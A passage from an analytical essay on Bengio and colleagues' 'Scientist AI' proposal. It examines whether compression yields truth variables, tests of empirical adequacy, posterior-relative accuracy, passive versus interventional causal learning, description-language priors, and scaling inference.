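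Suppose the textbook is right about 98% of compounds, and two laboratories have measured each compound without error. Adding a separate variable for the truth then saves 0.14 bits per compound, or about 140 bits for 1,000 compounds, because it explains why the laboratories agree with each other even where the textbook is wrong. With only one measurement per compound, it saves nothing. Compression therefore favours a variable for the truth if there are enough independent measurements, but adding this variable saves much less than having any shared cause at all. It seems plausible that there are enough independent measurements in chemistry, but this is much less certain for people's motives, where nearly all the evidence is what people say.

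Bengio and colleagues reply to this kind of worry that a variable's meaning is constrained by everything it helps explain, including translations, contradictions, logical consequences and measurements. A variable with the wrong meaning would fit some of these badly and lengthen the description. This is partly reassuring, but the description would be only slightly longer if the wrong meaning rarely led to wrong predictions. A similar problem arose with the coloured digits, where colour was usually a good enough substitute for shape in training.

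Assumption 4.11 is that, with enough data and computation, the system covers the intended meaning of the statements it has to judge. It can leave ambiguities unresolved, as long as it does not confidently rule out the intended reading without good evidence. In support, the paper cites the abilities of existing language models and the way a new sentence's meaning depends on its parts, but it also says that skill with language does not guarantee that a factual variable refers to what we intend.

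### Testing the two assumptions

Bengio and colleagues call these claims "empirical adequacy premises" and do not present them as proven. They suggest inspecting the hidden causes the system proposes and checking whether its answers about the same claim agree across contexts. They also suggest comparing its answers about whether a claim is true with its answers about whether someone made the claim, and checking that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. The system should also handle contradictions and logical consequences correctly, including in subjects where its training data consist mostly of communication acts.

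These tests could detect gross failures, but a variable that represented prevailing opinion might pass most of them, because prevailing opinion stays the same under translation and differs from what any one person said. A more discriminating test would use claims that most sources got wrong. One could remove the decisive measurements from the training data, leave in the indirect evidence against the popular answer, and see which answer the system assigns the higher probability. One could test the compression argument by comparing the code lengths of new records under models with and without factual variables.

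### Accuracy relative to the posterior

The paper's accuracy results also assume that the trained network's answers converge to the Bayesian posterior on the questions users ask. From this assumption, the paper proves that unjustifiably confident answers become vanishingly rare. The proof is valid but adds little to the assumption. For example, we might count a failure whenever the network gives a probability above 95% and the posterior gives one below 90%. Each failure is then an error of more than 5 percentage points, and the assumption already implies that errors of that size become rare.

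The assumption already covers distribution shift, because it concerns the questions that arise in use, which may differ from those in training. The paper also requires each future variable to share its mechanism with some past variable, so the underlying mechanisms must stay the same even when conditions change. If people in the umbrella town stop carrying umbrellas after a year of drizzle, the theory has to include a fixed rule for how recent weather affects their habits. This requirement is reasonable for laws of nature, but the design then assumes much of its robustness instead of deriving it from brevity.

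The paper measures accuracy against the posterior, which can be wrong when data are scarce. If neither the data nor the prior settles the causal direction, the accurate answer is that the direction is uncertain.

### Learning without acting

Scientist AI would train on a fixed data set and never act in the world to see what happens. In 2020, Goyal and Bengio wrote that passive observation may not be enough to discover an environment's causal structure, and that learners may have to act in it.

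In the umbrella town, we can't distinguish the two causal directions by observation alone, however long we watch, but we soon can by intervening. On days when someone opens every umbrella regardless of the weather, it should rain 30% of the time if rain causes umbrellas and 79% if umbrellas cause rain. If rain is the cause, each such day provides about 0.8 bits of evidence on average, so after seven such days the odds are typically about 50 to 1 in favour of the correct direction.

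The 2025 plan addresses this by having people run the experiments. The system proposes the ones it expects to be most informative about which theory is right, people add the results to the data, and the cycle repeats. Bengio and colleagues add in 2026 that separate software or people can also run searches and other tools, as long as the system treats the results only as evidence.

In principle, this answers the objection, because the theory of interventions doesn't require the learner to perform them itself. Scientific papers already describe many experiments, and they usually report what the experimenters changed. Most methods for unknown interventions have to work without that information.

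However, the reply does not guarantee that the data will include the right experiments. The 2026 paper requires the data to eventually supply all the information about the causal model that observable variables can provide. That could still leave a causal direction open if nobody ever runs the experiment that would settle it. Such ambiguity is harmless in the paper's example of indistinguishable models, one in which an object's mass in kilograms causes its mass in pounds and one with the reverse arrow, but it would matter if the question were whether a drug causes recovery.

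### The language of theories

A brevity prior depends on the language used to write the theories. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues called the choice of language an important question but left it open. The 2026 paper calls for a broad, "epistemically neutral" prior that gives every causal model some probability. Enough evidence can then overcome any theory's initial disadvantage.

This works only if the data can distinguish the theories. Suppose the language makes the theory that umbrellas cause rain 100 bits shorter than the correct one. Opening all the umbrellas would provide 0.8 bits of evidence a day against that theory, enough to cancel its advantage in about four months. Only watching the town would never cancel it, so the choice of language would permanently determine which theory is favored. The problem of language is therefore most serious where there are no interventions.

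Using natural language makes the choice of description language harder to avoid. "The market lost confidence" is a short explanation because people use the phrase often, not because the mechanism behind it is simple. If we count only the words, the prior favors familiar explanations as well as simple ones. Counting the bits needed to define the words as well requires choosing a language for the definitions.

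### The scale of inference

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had so far explored these sampling methods only for theories in narrow domains, short enough for networks much smaller than those of frontier AI systems to handle. They wrote that how to scale the methods up "remains to be shown". A theory of even one science may involve thousands of variables, and the system would also have to choose those variables itself.

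The Scientist AI proposal compares the search for theories to exploring a mountain range with only an altimeter. The explorer cannot be sure that a mountain exists until they have stood on it, and a sampler can likewise miss a good theory. To address this, the proposal suggests giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates. This would stop the system from overlooking those theories, but it would not ensure that the system finds ones nobody has thought of.

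An appendix to the 2026 paper addresses concerns about intractable inference. The paper's guarantees hold only in the limit of enough data and computation. Short of that limit, averaging over several sampled explanations should reduce the errors, and users should leave a margin for those that remain. For example, if estimates are within 3 percentage points of the posterior, an estimate of 5% means the posterior is at most 8%.

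Such a margin requires a bound on the error, and Bengio and colleagues leave measuring that error to future work. It may be hard to measure when it matters most. If the sampler has missed the best theory, the theories it did find might all agree, and their agreement would look like certainty. I think this is the plan's least resolved difficulty, since well-chosen experiments can at least partly address the other two objections.
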